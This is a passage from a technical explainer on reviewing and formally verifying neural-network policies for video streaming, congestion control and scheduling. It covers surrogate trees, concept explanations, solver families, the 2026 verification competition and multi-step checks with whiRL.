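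The trees can be hard to read. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) used Trustee on Gelato, a more recent video policy. The full tree had 195 questions and 196 possible endings, and its longest path ran through 13 levels. A pruned version still had 61 questions. To explain why Gelato chose low quality in one case where the buffer was recovering, an engineer had to follow seven conditions about the buffer, earlier chunk sizes and upcoming qualities at different times.

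Trees grow this large partly because each question compares one input with one constant. Facebook's formula weighs predicted bandwidth against the buffer, so the border between two qualities slopes across the map. A tree can only approximate that border with a staircase, and each step needs another question.

### What 99 percent agreement means

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of test observations on which it gives the same answer as the policy. For n observations x₁, …, xₙ, a policy f and a surrogate f′:

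fidelity = (number of i for which f(xᵢ) = f′(xᵢ)) / n

A surrogate with 99 percent fidelity differs from the network on 100 of every 10,000 decisions. Pensieve makes 10,000 decisions in about 11 hours of video, while a sender that changes its rate 20 times a second makes that many in a little over eight minutes.

The 100 errors need not be spread evenly. If 100 of the 10,000 observations involve heavy packet loss, a tree could be wrong about all of them and still score 99 percent. An engineer who read that tree would learn how the policy behaves on a healthy link but would be misled about how it behaves on a failing one. The fitting program is also more likely to get rare cases wrong, because adding a question that fixes a few of them improves the overall score very little.

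A better report gives the fidelity separately for each kind of situation that matters. If the surrogate and the policy agree on all 300 independent observations drawn from heavy-loss conditions, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 percent of such observations. This assumes that future observations resemble the test set, but an attacker can deliberately look for observations on which the two disagree.

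Fidelity can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. Patel and colleagues report that Trustee's full tree matched Aurora on only 21.5 percent of decisions. They had divided Aurora's output into fixed steps, from halving the rate to doubling it, and the fidelity formula counts a choice one step away as entirely wrong. The average size of the error would show whether the tree was nearly right or badly wrong.

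An engineer can also treat each path through the tree as a conjecture, such as "below six seconds of buffer and 1,250 kilobits per second of throughput, the policy picks 300", and use a verifier to check it on the network itself. If the proof succeeds, the claim holds no matter how faithful the tree is. If it fails, the counterexample is an observation where the tree's explanation is false.

### Explaining decisions with concepts

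Patel and colleagues' tool, Agua, explains decisions in phrases a network engineer might use, such as "rapidly depleting buffer". During setup, a language model drafts a list of concepts from survey papers, and people edit it. The final lists had 16 concepts for video and eight for congestion control. The language model then writes a short description of each recorded observation, and a second model scores how close that description is in meaning to each concept. Agua rounds the scores to low, medium or high.

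Agua uses these records to train a small neural network to predict the concept levels from the values in the policy's hidden layers. It also trains a linear formula to reproduce the policy's decision from the predicted levels, and the terms of that formula are the explanation. Agua no longer needs the language model after training.

In the Gelato case that took seven conditions to explain, Agua's main term was "extreme network degradation". The records support this, since the time to deliver a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three and then fallen only to two.

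Patel and colleagues compared the fidelity of both tools on Gelato, Aurora and LUCID, a network that detects floods of malicious traffic:

| Network | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video) | 94.6% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 21.5% | 23.5% | 93.6% |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 99.1% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

The comparison favours Agua, because Trustee's tree works from the raw inputs while Agua starts from hidden values the policy has already computed. Only Agua's last step is readable. The step that decides whether an observation counts as "extreme network degradation" is a neural network, so the reader has to trust the label. Patel and colleagues also warn that Agua, like Metis and Trustee, can't offer exact guarantees. If several lines of reasoning lead to the same decision, the explanation may describe one that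 the policy did not use.

In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026) measured how much of the variation in the models' internal values across observations lies in directions associated with Agua's concepts. The share was about 13 percent for video and for attack detection, and about 9 percent for congestion control. So a surrogate can reproduce most of a policy's decisions from concepts that cover a small part of what varies inside it. The uncovered part may be irrelevant noise, or it may matter in rare situations. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with little variation can still be critical to a decision.

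They also report a more favourable measure, which considers only the strongest directions of variation. On this measure, the concepts cover the directions that account for about 76 percent of the variation in congestion control and roughly 58 to 64 percent in the other two cases. These figures mostly reflect how concentrated the variation is rather than the choice of concepts, because once the analysis keeps only eight directions, almost any eight concept vectors will cover them completely, including vectors chosen at random. They also give 3,096 internal dimensions for all three models, which is hard to reconcile with the 48 hidden neurons of the original Aurora.

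Explanations can still help with debugging. Patel and colleagues noticed that Aurora's throughput swung widely on a stable link. The phrase "rapidly increasing latency" kept appearing in Agua's explanations, and the researchers concluded that the policy had too little information to interpret changes in latency. They added average latency to its inputs, lengthened its history from 10 intervals to 15, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration during training. The new version's throughput stayed close to the link's capacity.

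This is roughly what code review is supposed to achieve. Someone understood a fault, proposed changes that others can read, and showed that the result was better. A strict reviewer would have asked for the changes one at a time, because the experiment can't show which one fixed the problem or whether the explanation was right.

### Running the surrogate instead of the network

If the tree only explains the network, every disagreement between them is a false explanation. If the tree runs in the network's place, as NVIDIA's did on its test cluster, a disagreement is just a difference from an older policy. The tree is now the thing to review, and what counts is its own performance. A reviewer can read its rules, compare two versions of it and give each rule an owner. (Distillation into a smaller neural network has other benefits, but it does not make the policy readable.)

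Replacing a network with a surrogate can reduce performance. Facebook's formula, for example, caused more stalls in simulation than the network it replaced. Engineers also need to rebuild the surrogate whenever they retrain the network. The new tree may test quite different conditions even if the behaviour has barely changed, which makes the next review harder.

A simpler controller is not necessarily safer. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) studied neural networks trained on simple benchmark problems, along with smaller networks and symbolic formulas that stood in for them. Controllers with high average rewards still had many persistent bad solutions, meaning runs that keep earning low reward, and the simpler controllers had more of them. The paper uses computer-assisted proofs to show that some of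 these runs exist and are not artefacts of a simulator's rounding. In some cases the controller repeats the same cycle forever.

The same might happen to a sender that settles at a tenth of a link's capacity and stays there. Reading its rules one at a time might not reveal the problem, because each rule can look reasonable even when together they create a loop. Benchmark problems are much simpler than Internet traffic, and the finding may not hold for every surrogate. But it is a good reason to repeat the network's tests and proofs on any surrogate that replaces the network.

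### Policies written by language models

Language models now offer a way to skip the network altogether. A search program asks a language model for a policy written as ordinary code, scores it in a simulator, and asks for improvements on the best candidates. AlphaEvolve found Google's scheduling rule this way. The rule ranks the machines that could run a waiting job, and Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper prints it in full. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same ratio for memory:

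score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose the job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 free processors and 40 free gigabytes has c = m = 0.2 and scores −2.4. A machine with 4 free processors and 80 free gigabytes has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The rule picks the first machine because the job would use the same share of both resources there. On the second machine, the job would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, leaving 2 processors and 72 gigabytes, some of which might go unused.

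Nobody chose the terms m/c and c/m for a stated reason, just as nobody chose the −5 in the toy network. But the rule that produced Google's measured gain is short enough that an engineer can review it in a few minutes and work out what the terms do. A reviewer can see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no processor time, so another part of the scheduler has to rule that out. The formula also prefers emptier machines when the balance is equal, which could leave no machine free for a very large job. A bad score does limited damage because the scheduler has already excluded machines that can't run the job.

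PolicySmith, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin presented in 2025, applies the same idea to two other tasks. For web caching, which means deciding which files to keep close to users, its programs outperformed established rules on standard recordings of traffic. For congestion control, it produced programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel code must not crash the machine, but code that meets this requirement can still send data far too fast on a crowded link.

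Engineers can review a policy written as readable code much as they review other software, but the review has the usual weaknesses. The search optimises a score in a simulator, just as reinforcement learning does, so a program can exploit conditions that don't exist in the real system. Longer programs may contain dozens of constants that no one can justify, and a language model's comments may describe what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. A proof of safety also doesn't guarantee that a program does its job, as the stalled rolling-mill program showed.

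For a new task, it therefore makes sense to try generated code first and use a neural network only if it performs well enough to justify the loss of readability. We can't tell from Google's gain or PolicySmith's results how often generated code will be good enough. Scheduling and caching rules can rank options with a short formula, but a task whose best policy combines many noisy measurements may not have a formula that short.

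### What aviation asks for in place of review

Aviation regulators have had to decide what to accept when nobody can review a program's logic line by line. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to requirements. It also requires structural coverage, meaning that tests must exercise the parts of the program. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

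A neural network can meet some of these demands without anyone learning much about it. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, point out that a single input can run every statement in a network's code, so one test achieves full statement coverage whatever the weights are. Trying to trace a requirement, such as slowing down under heavy loss, to its implementation doesn't help either, because no particular weight implements it.

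The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance", which traces requirements to data and test results instead of lines of code. Under its 2024 guidance, developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. They must also document the training process, verify the trained model against its requirements, and then verify the version that runs on the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness for public comment, while the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were drafting a matching industry standard.

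## Proving a property of a single decision

Decision maps and surrogate trees describe only part of what a policy does and leave the rest unchecked. A verifier covers every input in a range, including inputs nobody thought to try. However, it can check only one narrow property at a time and may time out without a result.

### The query and its possible answers

The question is always whether, given a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true. Q is the opposite of the requirement, so any such input is a counterexample. In the Aurora example, Q was N(x) ≥ 0.

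If a counterexample exists, the verifier can return it, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on it. If none exists, the requirement holds throughout the range. Kazak and colleagues call these two results "sat" (satisfiable) and "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which are easy to misread because "unsat" is the good result. Other tools print "falsified" and "verified", or "unsafe" and "safe". A third answer, "unknown", usually means that the verifier ran out of time, and it is not evidence for or against the requirement.

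A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always produces either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" for every query would be sound. Dethise and colleagues contrast complete tools, which scale poorly to large networks, with sound but incomplete ones, which analyze a safe approximation of the network. If the approximation satisfies the requirement, so does the network, but the network may satisfy it even when the approximation doesn't. In practice the difference is smaller, because a complete verifier with a time limit also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

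### Why no known method is always fast

Kazak and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, even in simple cases. This means, in part, that a counterexample is easy to find given a correct hint about which neurons are on and which are off. The hint reduces the network to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find an input that fits it.

Second, a verification query can encode 3-SAT, a famous hard problem. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three alternatives, such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks built from such problems. Each has one hidden layer, and the following construction gives networks of the same size.

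Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes the neuron ReLU(q − p − r). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values such as 0.5, each variable also gets a term, ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) for p, which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. The query is whether any input makes the sum of the clause neurons and the sum of these extra terms both zero. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known method does that.

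This result is for the worst case, and a particular policy may be much easier to verify. Over a narrow range of inputs, many neurons stay on or stay off, so the verifier has far fewer on/off combinations to check.

### Bounding the toy network

The toy network from the first section is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose both inputs can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that the output always stays below 10. The simplest form of bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value of each sum, applies ReLU to both, and moves on to the next layer:

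```
x1 + 2·x2 + 1     from −2 to 4      a from 0 to 4
−5·x1 + x2 + 2    from −4 to 8      b from 0 to 8
−2a + b + 1       from −7 to 9      c from 0 to 9
3a + b − 3        from −3 to 17     d from 0 to 17
c − 2d            from −34 to 9
```

The output can't exceed 9, which proves the requirement for infinitely many inputs with a few lines of arithmetic.

"Always below 5" is also true, but these bounds don't prove it. The output's upper bound of 9 comes from taking c = 9 and d = 0 together, and no input produces that pair. For c to be 9, a must be 0 and b must be 8. Then d is 5 and the output is −1. The bounds treat c and d as independent, although both depend on a and b.

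Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. Suppose that 3a + b − 3 is zero or negative. Then d = 0, b is at most 3 − 3a, and the output equals c. Either c is 0, or

output = −2a + b + 1 ≤ −2a + (3 − 3a) + 1 = 4 − 5a

Now suppose that 3a + b − 3 is positive, so that d = 3a + b − 3 and b is more than 3 − 3a. If c is 0, the output is −2d, which is negative. Otherwise

output = (−2a + b + 1) − 2(3a + b − 3) = 7 − 8a − b < 4 − 5a

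Since a is never negative, the output is at most 4. The input (−0.3, −0.5) reaches this maximum, with a = 0, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 0. "Always below 5" therefore holds, and "always below 4" fails, with that input as its counterexample. The proof required checking only four combinations of c and d instead of all 16 patterns, because it doesn't depend on whether a or b is on.

### Three families of solver

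Practical verifiers automate this kind of argument. They differ mainly in how they choose the cases and how cheaply they can dismiss one.

Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over logical cases with a solver for linear arithmetic. Marabou, which Kazak and colleagues used in their 2019 work, is one such solver. It finds values that satisfy the linear equations, measures how badly they violate the ReLU rules, and tries to reduce the violation to zero, splitting into cases on individual neurons where necessary. It can also divide a query into parts and work on them in parallel. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the reason and skips later cases that would fail in the same way.

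Mixed-integer programming (MIP) turns the whole query into a problem for a general optimisation program such as Gurobi or CPLEX. Each neuron gets a variable z that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a helper variable s that absorbs any negative sum. For neuron b in the toy network, the constraints are:

−5·x1 + x2 + 2 = b − s, with b ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
if z = 1, then s = 0
if z = 0, then b = 0

The solver first lets z take fractional values, which gives a quick but loose bound, and then fixes the switches one at a time. Dethise and colleagues use similar switches to state that one output is the largest. They need this for Pensieve, whose last step converts its six scores into probabilities with softmax. The solver can't represent softmax exactly, but softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the most probable bitrate always has the highest score and the solver can ignore the conversion.

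The third family combines bound propagation with branch and bound, which means repeatedly dividing the problem and discarding the parts whose bounds already settle the question. Its leading tool is α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Instead of plain intervals, it keeps linear formulas, which preserve some of the connection between neurons. In the toy network, the sum inside c runs from −7 to 9, and a straight line drawn between those two ends lies above the ReLU curve. This gives c ≤ (9/16)(−2a + b + 8). For d, any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower limit, d ≥ α(3a + b − 3). Choosing α = 9/32 makes b cancel:

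output ≤ (9/16)(−2a + b + 8) − (9/16)(3a + b − 3) = (9/16)(11 − 5a) ≤ 6.19

This is much better than 9, but still not below 5. The tool automatically searches for good slopes, which are the α in its name. The β stands for extra multipliers that add the condition behind each split, such as 3a + b ≤ 3, to the calculation. The tool can split on whether a neuron is on or cut the input range into smaller boxes. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once. They argue that SMT and MIP solvers scale worse because these solvers make little use of such hardware.

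### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same queries, on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" earns none. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of queries gets 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 sets and 3,373 queries, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

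| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. SuperSimple, which is deliberately basic, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, runs one round of bound propagation if that fails, and then stops. It still solved 46 percent of the queries, so an engineer can expect a quick first attempt to answer many easy queries. Marabou did not take part.

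The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The organisers can easily expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a genuine counterexample to the same property. Two of the 24 sets are meant to expose false proofs. The 3-SAT networks have answers known in advance, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so that a separate program could check each "verified" answer.

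Tools have improved a lot on ACAS Xu, one of the oldest test sets. It contains 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The set's 186 queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

Image classifiers remain harder to verify. On a set of 60 robustness queries, the best tool solved 63.3 percent. The set's designer chose 18 of them because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds, so the figure is a poor guide to typical queries. The sets also include networks that choose video quality, and some of the queries on these networks are about whether a larger input always gives a larger output.

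### Small queries about DeepRM and Pensieve

A query can be easy even for a network with many inputs if the property fixes most of them. Kazak and colleagues checked their four DeepRM properties on a laptop, and the queries took a few seconds each on average. Only one property held:

| Situation | Required decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster free, five small jobs waiting | Start one of the jobs | Violated |
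| Whole cluster free, one large job waiting | Start that job | Proved |
| Cluster full, five small jobs waiting | Wait | Violated |
| Cluster full, five large jobs waiting | Wait | Violated |

The first failure matters most for performance because it means DeepRM can leave half a cluster idle while work is waiting. But Kazak and colleagues held the waiting jobs and the backlog constant and varied only the values that mark resources as free or taken. The counterexamples may therefore depend on combinations of these values that rarely or never occur. Running the queries again with only the values that the simulator produces would show whether the fault could appear in use.

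Kazak and colleagues also found cases in which Pensieve should have picked the highest quality, because the buffer was quite full and high-quality chunks were arriving quickly. In 55 of the counterexamples, it picked the lowest quality. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such failures, since results depend on how the network was trained and some real systems override the network with separate sanity checks.

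Letting a few more inputs vary can make a query much harder to solve. Dethise and colleagues checked whether arbitrary values for the recorded download times could change Pensieve's decision in a situation with steady throughput. When only the four most recent download times could vary, the solver proved in about seven seconds that the decision never changes, but when all of them could vary, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample in an hour.

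### How diffRL compares two decisions

The robustness and monotonicity properties that Zangooei and colleagues check are harder to verify, because almost every input can vary. Their tool, diffRL, puts two copies of the policy into one query and gives x to the first and the shifted observation x + s to the second.

This creates a difficulty for policies that score each action in a list and take the one with the highest score. Solvers work well if the engineer already knows which action that is, because "action 4 has the highest score" can be written as a short list of inequalities. When x can be anything in a wide range, the engineer doesn't know this in advance, because either copy of the network might choose any action.

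diffRL therefore lists every pair of actions that would break the property and writes a separate query for each pair. Number Pensieve's bitrates from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest), and suppose that better throughput must never lower the choice by three levels or more. Six pairs break this rule: 4 to 1, 5 to 1, 5 to 2, 6 to 1, 6 to 2 and 6 to 3. If L¹ stands for the scores from the first copy and L² for those from the second, the query for "6 to 1" asks whether any permitted x and s satisfy

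L¹₆ ≥ L¹ₜ and L²₁ ≥ L²ₜ for every action t

Checking a policy with n actions for drops of d or more levels takes (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2 queries. For CMARS, the policy that divides radio capacity, this means 28 queries with 15 actions and a threshold of eight levels, and 105 with 30 actions and a threshold of 16. Robustness forbids large rises as well as large drops, so checking it takes twice as many queries. Each query has a limit of 600 seconds, so the 210 robustness queries for the larger CMARS would take 35 hours in the worst case if run one after another.

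The division into pairs is exact, meaning that the property is false if and only if at least one query has a solution. Proving the property therefore requires showing that every query is safe (has no solution). If 104 queries are safe and one is unknown, the property is still unproved, so a high share of safe queries can make a policy look better checked than it is.

Aurora needs no such list because its output is a single number. Zangooei and colleagues treat that number as the average of a random draw with a standard deviation of 0.5, and count a violation only if the average moves from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. For robustness, they also check the opposite direction. When the average moves that far, their formula gives at least a 48 percent chance that two independent draws reverse from speeding up to slowing down, although the paper reports about 40 percent. A smaller reversal, such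 as from 0.2 to −0.2, does not count as a violation.

### What diffRL found

In one situation, a version of CMARS with 30 possible allocations gave a group of users 3 units of radio capacity. After a shift of at most 0.001 in its inputs, which all run from 0 to 1, it gave the same group 29 units. Measurement noise could easily cause a shift of that size.

In this case, few devices were active and traffic was light, so the immediate harm might be only wasted capacity. A second counterexample, from a version with 15 allocations, is more worrying. The queues were about half full and the group's service guarantees had recently been broken. A shift of at most 0.01 cut the allocation from 9 units to 1, when the group needed capacity most. The score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, which means that the neural network's function is very steep at that point and that a near tie between the two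 options doesn't explain the change.

For Pensieve, the solvers settled most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60 or 80 percent of its range. More queries timed out as the ranges grew towards 100 percent. As with Aurora, the proofs over reduced ranges cover little of the full input space. Restricting every input to the middle 80 percent of its range leaves less than 2 percent of the space by volume. Violations became rarer as training went on, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe at one stage of training were unsafe at a later one. An engineer who retrains a policy therefore has to prove its properties again.

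### Choosing a solver

No solver did best on every network. Gurobi was the only one to settle every query for the CMARS networks with two hidden layers, but it timed out on some queries for the two networks with three. On one of those, Marabou found up to 30 percent more violations than Gurobi. On the other, Gurobi proved more queries safe than Marabou, and α,β-CROWN finished every query.

On Aurora, all three solvers proved the properties over the middle 70 percent of each range. Over the full ranges, where the properties fail, only Gurobi found the violations.

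Marabou could not run on Pensieve because the network begins by splitting its input into separate groups, an operation Marabou doesn't support. For the larger of two Pensieve networks, about 60 percent of the queries that Gurobi or α,β-CROWN could settle were ones that only one of the two tools could settle, so using both left far fewer unknowns than using either alone.

These results seem at odds with the competition, where α,β-CROWN came first by solving 94 percent of the queries. Hardware may explain part of the difference. Zangooei and colleagues name only the processor of their test machine, an Intel Xeon Silver 4314. If the machine had no GPU, α,β-CROWN ran without its main advantage. They also had to extend the tool so that it could split the input range instead of the neurons while using the conditions on the outputs to tighten its bounds. This combination worked best on their queries,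 so someone who downloads the standard version may get different results.

Gurobi is a sensible first choice for a policy with a few dozen neurons. It settled every query on the small CMARS networks and was the only solver to finish on Aurora's full ranges. α,β-CROWN is the better first choice for a larger network or where a GPU is available. Marabou is worth adding when the others time out, if it supports the network's layers.

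Before running any of these solvers, an engineer should spend a few minutes on a gradient search like SuperSimple's, because one confirmed counterexample makes a long proof attempt pointless. If every solver times out, the engineer can split the operating range into smaller boxes and check each one separately. The property is then proved for the boxes that pass, and the report on the policy should list the others as unproved.

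## Proving behaviour over a sequence of decisions

If a verifier proves a property for every input in a range, the property holds at every step of a run whose observations stay in that range. This is enough for some requirements, but others depend on a sequence of decisions. For example, a sender can keep its rate on an empty link for one interval without harm, but keeping it forever is a fault. Checking single decisions can't reveal that fault, because each action changes the state of the link and therefore what the policy observes next.

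To prove anything about a policy's behaviour over a whole run, engineers need both the policy and a model of its environment. They know the policy's weights exactly but rarely know the environment that precisely, and the model they choose largely determines what they can prove.

### Which observation can follow which

The usual model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states and the conditions introduced earlier for starting states (I), transitions (T), and bad or good states (B and G). In whiRL, the tool that Eliyahu and colleagues built, each state is one observation. The policies it checks are deterministic, so the observation determines the action.

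For Aurora, any observation can be a starting state, since a route change or a new competing sender can alter conditions at any moment. The transition relation comes from the history window. Aurora sees ten intervals, e₁ to e₁₀, with three statistics for each. After a decision, the oldest interval drops out and a new one enters:

x = (e₁, e₂, …, e₁₀)
x′ = (e₂, e₃, …, e₁₁)

So 27 of the 30 numbers in x′ are copies, and the verifier has to consider only three new ones at each step. On a real link, those three would depend on the sending rate, the capacity and other traffic. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the network's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry, but none of Aurora's three statistics is a sending rate. In the model as described, almost any new statistics can follow any action. For example, a sender could cut its rate a hundred times in a row and still lose half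 its packets, although on most real links the loss would have stopped long before then.

An over-permissive transition relation includes every transition that can happen and some that can't. Proofs remain valid, because if no run in the model breaks the requirement, no real run does either. But a counterexample may be spurious because it contains an impossible step, so engineers should replay each one in a simulator before treating it as a fault. Leaving out a transition that can happen is worse, because the tool may then report a proof even though the deployed policy can fail.

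Pensieve's relation ties the action more closely to the next observation. The number of chunks left must fall by one, and the last bitrate in the new observation must match the policy's choice. Every run starts with one chunk already downloaded at the second-lowest quality. However, the published relation has no rule for the buffer, which in a real player shrinks by the download time and grows by four seconds with each chunk. A counterexample could therefore contain buffer levels that can't follow one another.

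### Searching runs of limited length

Bounded model checking looks for violations in runs of a chosen length k. For a safety property, the query asks whether any observations x₁, …, x_k satisfy

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(x_k))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". For a liveness property, every state must fail to be good (¬ means "not"), and the last must repeat an earlier one:

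I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k) ∧ (x_k = x₁ ∨ … ∨ x_k = x_{k−1})

whiRL turns either formula into an ordinary query by placing k copies of the network side by side, one per decision, and using T to link their inputs. The verifier then treats the whole run as a single decision by a larger network. Eight steps of Aurora's 48-neuron policy need 384 neurons, and the limit on the number of on/off patterns rises from 2⁴⁸ to 2³⁸⁴. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time allows.

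Finding short loops takes less computation because of the history window. If two observations alternate forever, the ten intervals in the window must alternate between two sets of three statistics, so the search covers six numbers instead of 30.

If the search finds no violation, a longer run may still contain one. The search can also miss liveness violations because it looks for loops, and a run of real-valued observations can continue forever without meeting the requirement or exactly repeating an observation.

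### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues ran these queries in 2021 with Marabou on a single processor thread:

| Requirement | Result | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora 1: on an excellent link, do not stay at the current rate forever | No violation up to k = 10 | Seconds |
| Aurora 2: on an excellent link, eventually speed up | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora 3: under heavy loss, slow down | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
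| Aurora 4: under heavy loss, eventually slow down | No violation up to k = 8, no answer for 9 or 10 | Seconds to hours, with a 24-hour limit |
| Pensieve 1: in good conditions, do not keep choosing the lowest quality | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve 2: in poor conditions, do not keep choosing higher qualities | No violation for k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |

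In the counterexample to Aurora's property 2, the sender keeps lowering its rate on an excellent link until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. This could plausibly happen on a real link, because a sender that uses less and less of the link causes no loss or delay, so its measurements stay excellent. The counterexample to property 3 is a single observation with high, fluctuating loss, for which the output is exactly zero.

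For Property 4, queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. Faster solvers and hardware would allow more steps, but each extra step still adds another copy of the network.

For Pensieve, k = 8 corresponds to a 36-second video. A two-hour film has 1,800 chunks, so the check that found no violation of property 2 covers only a tiny part of it.

A violation by the deterministic version of Pensieve also might not occur in the original. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that the randomness in many learned policies can interrupt bad patterns of behaviour.

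### From limited runs to unlimited ones

With k-induction, a tool can sometimes prove a property for runs of any length. To prove safety, it checks that no run reaches a bad state in its first k steps, and that k acceptable states in a row, starting anywhere, can never lead to a bad one. If both hold, no run can reach a bad state, because the first bad state would have to occur either within the first k steps or right after k acceptable states.

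For liveness, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a single query. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, asks whether k states in a row can all fail to be good, whatever the first one is:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k)

The tool searches for a sequence of k decisions that contains no good state. If none exists, every stretch of k decisions contains at least one good state, however long the run. This also rules out runs that avoid good states forever without repeating a state. If such a sequence does exist, it provides little information, and the tool tries a larger k.

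The toy network from the first section is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and after every positive output each input rises by between 1/4 and 1/2, up to a maximum of 1. The requirement is that the output does not stay positive forever. Starting from (−1, −1) with the smallest increases, the outputs are 1, 2, 3, 2 and −3. Four positive outputs in a row are therefore possible, so queries with k up to 4 can neither prove nor disprove the requirement.

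With k = 5, the query has no solution. After four increases, both inputs are at least 0, so neuron a is at least 1. The case analysis in the previous section showed that a positive output is at most 4 − 5a, so the output can be positive only if a is below 0.8. The fifth output therefore can't be positive, and the requirement holds for runs of any length.

The proof depends on the minimum increase of 1/4. Eliyahu and colleagues' version of the example has the same network and differs only in its transition relation, which allows increases of zero. The inputs can then stay at (−0.5, −0.5), where the output is 3, so the requirement fails.

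### What whiRL 2.0 proved

Amir and colleagues proved Aurora's property 4 with k = 5 in about four and a half hours, which means that under persistent heavy loss, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate. The proof needed only 240 neurons, whereas the bounded search had timed out at k = 9 with 432.

Neither the property nor the guarantee sets a minimum for how much the rate must fall. If the output repeatedly goes through a cycle of four 1s and then a value barely below zero, the rate doubles in about 35 decisions while half the packets are being lost.

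They also report proving property 2 with k = 2 within seconds. That would mean that on an excellent link, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate. The earlier paper had reported a counterexample to this property, in which the sender keeps lowering its rate. Both results can't be true of the same network and formula, and the later paper does not explain the conflict. The two teams share two members, but they may have checked differently trained networks. The encoding mistake that Eliyahu and colleagues confirmed in one of their Aurora properties could also be the cause. Running the network on the observations in the counterexample would resolve the conflict in seconds.

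Amir and colleagues proved a version of property 2 with k = 1 for Pensieve in about 20 minutes. The proof covers only cases where the buffer holds exactly four seconds and all eight recorded download times are equal, at one of 111 values between 4 and 15 seconds. The original property treats any quality above the lowest as a violation, but the formula in their appendix rules out only the highest of the policy's six qualities. That is the worst choice in these situations, but the policy could still choose the second-highest.

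### Looking for an invariant

An invariant is a condition φ that is true of every starting state and stays true after every transition:

I(x) ⇒ φ(x)
φ(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ⇒ φ(x′)

If φ also excludes every bad state, no run can reach one. The check involves just one transition, so it needs no long chain of network copies. Finding φ is hard, and no program can do it in every case.

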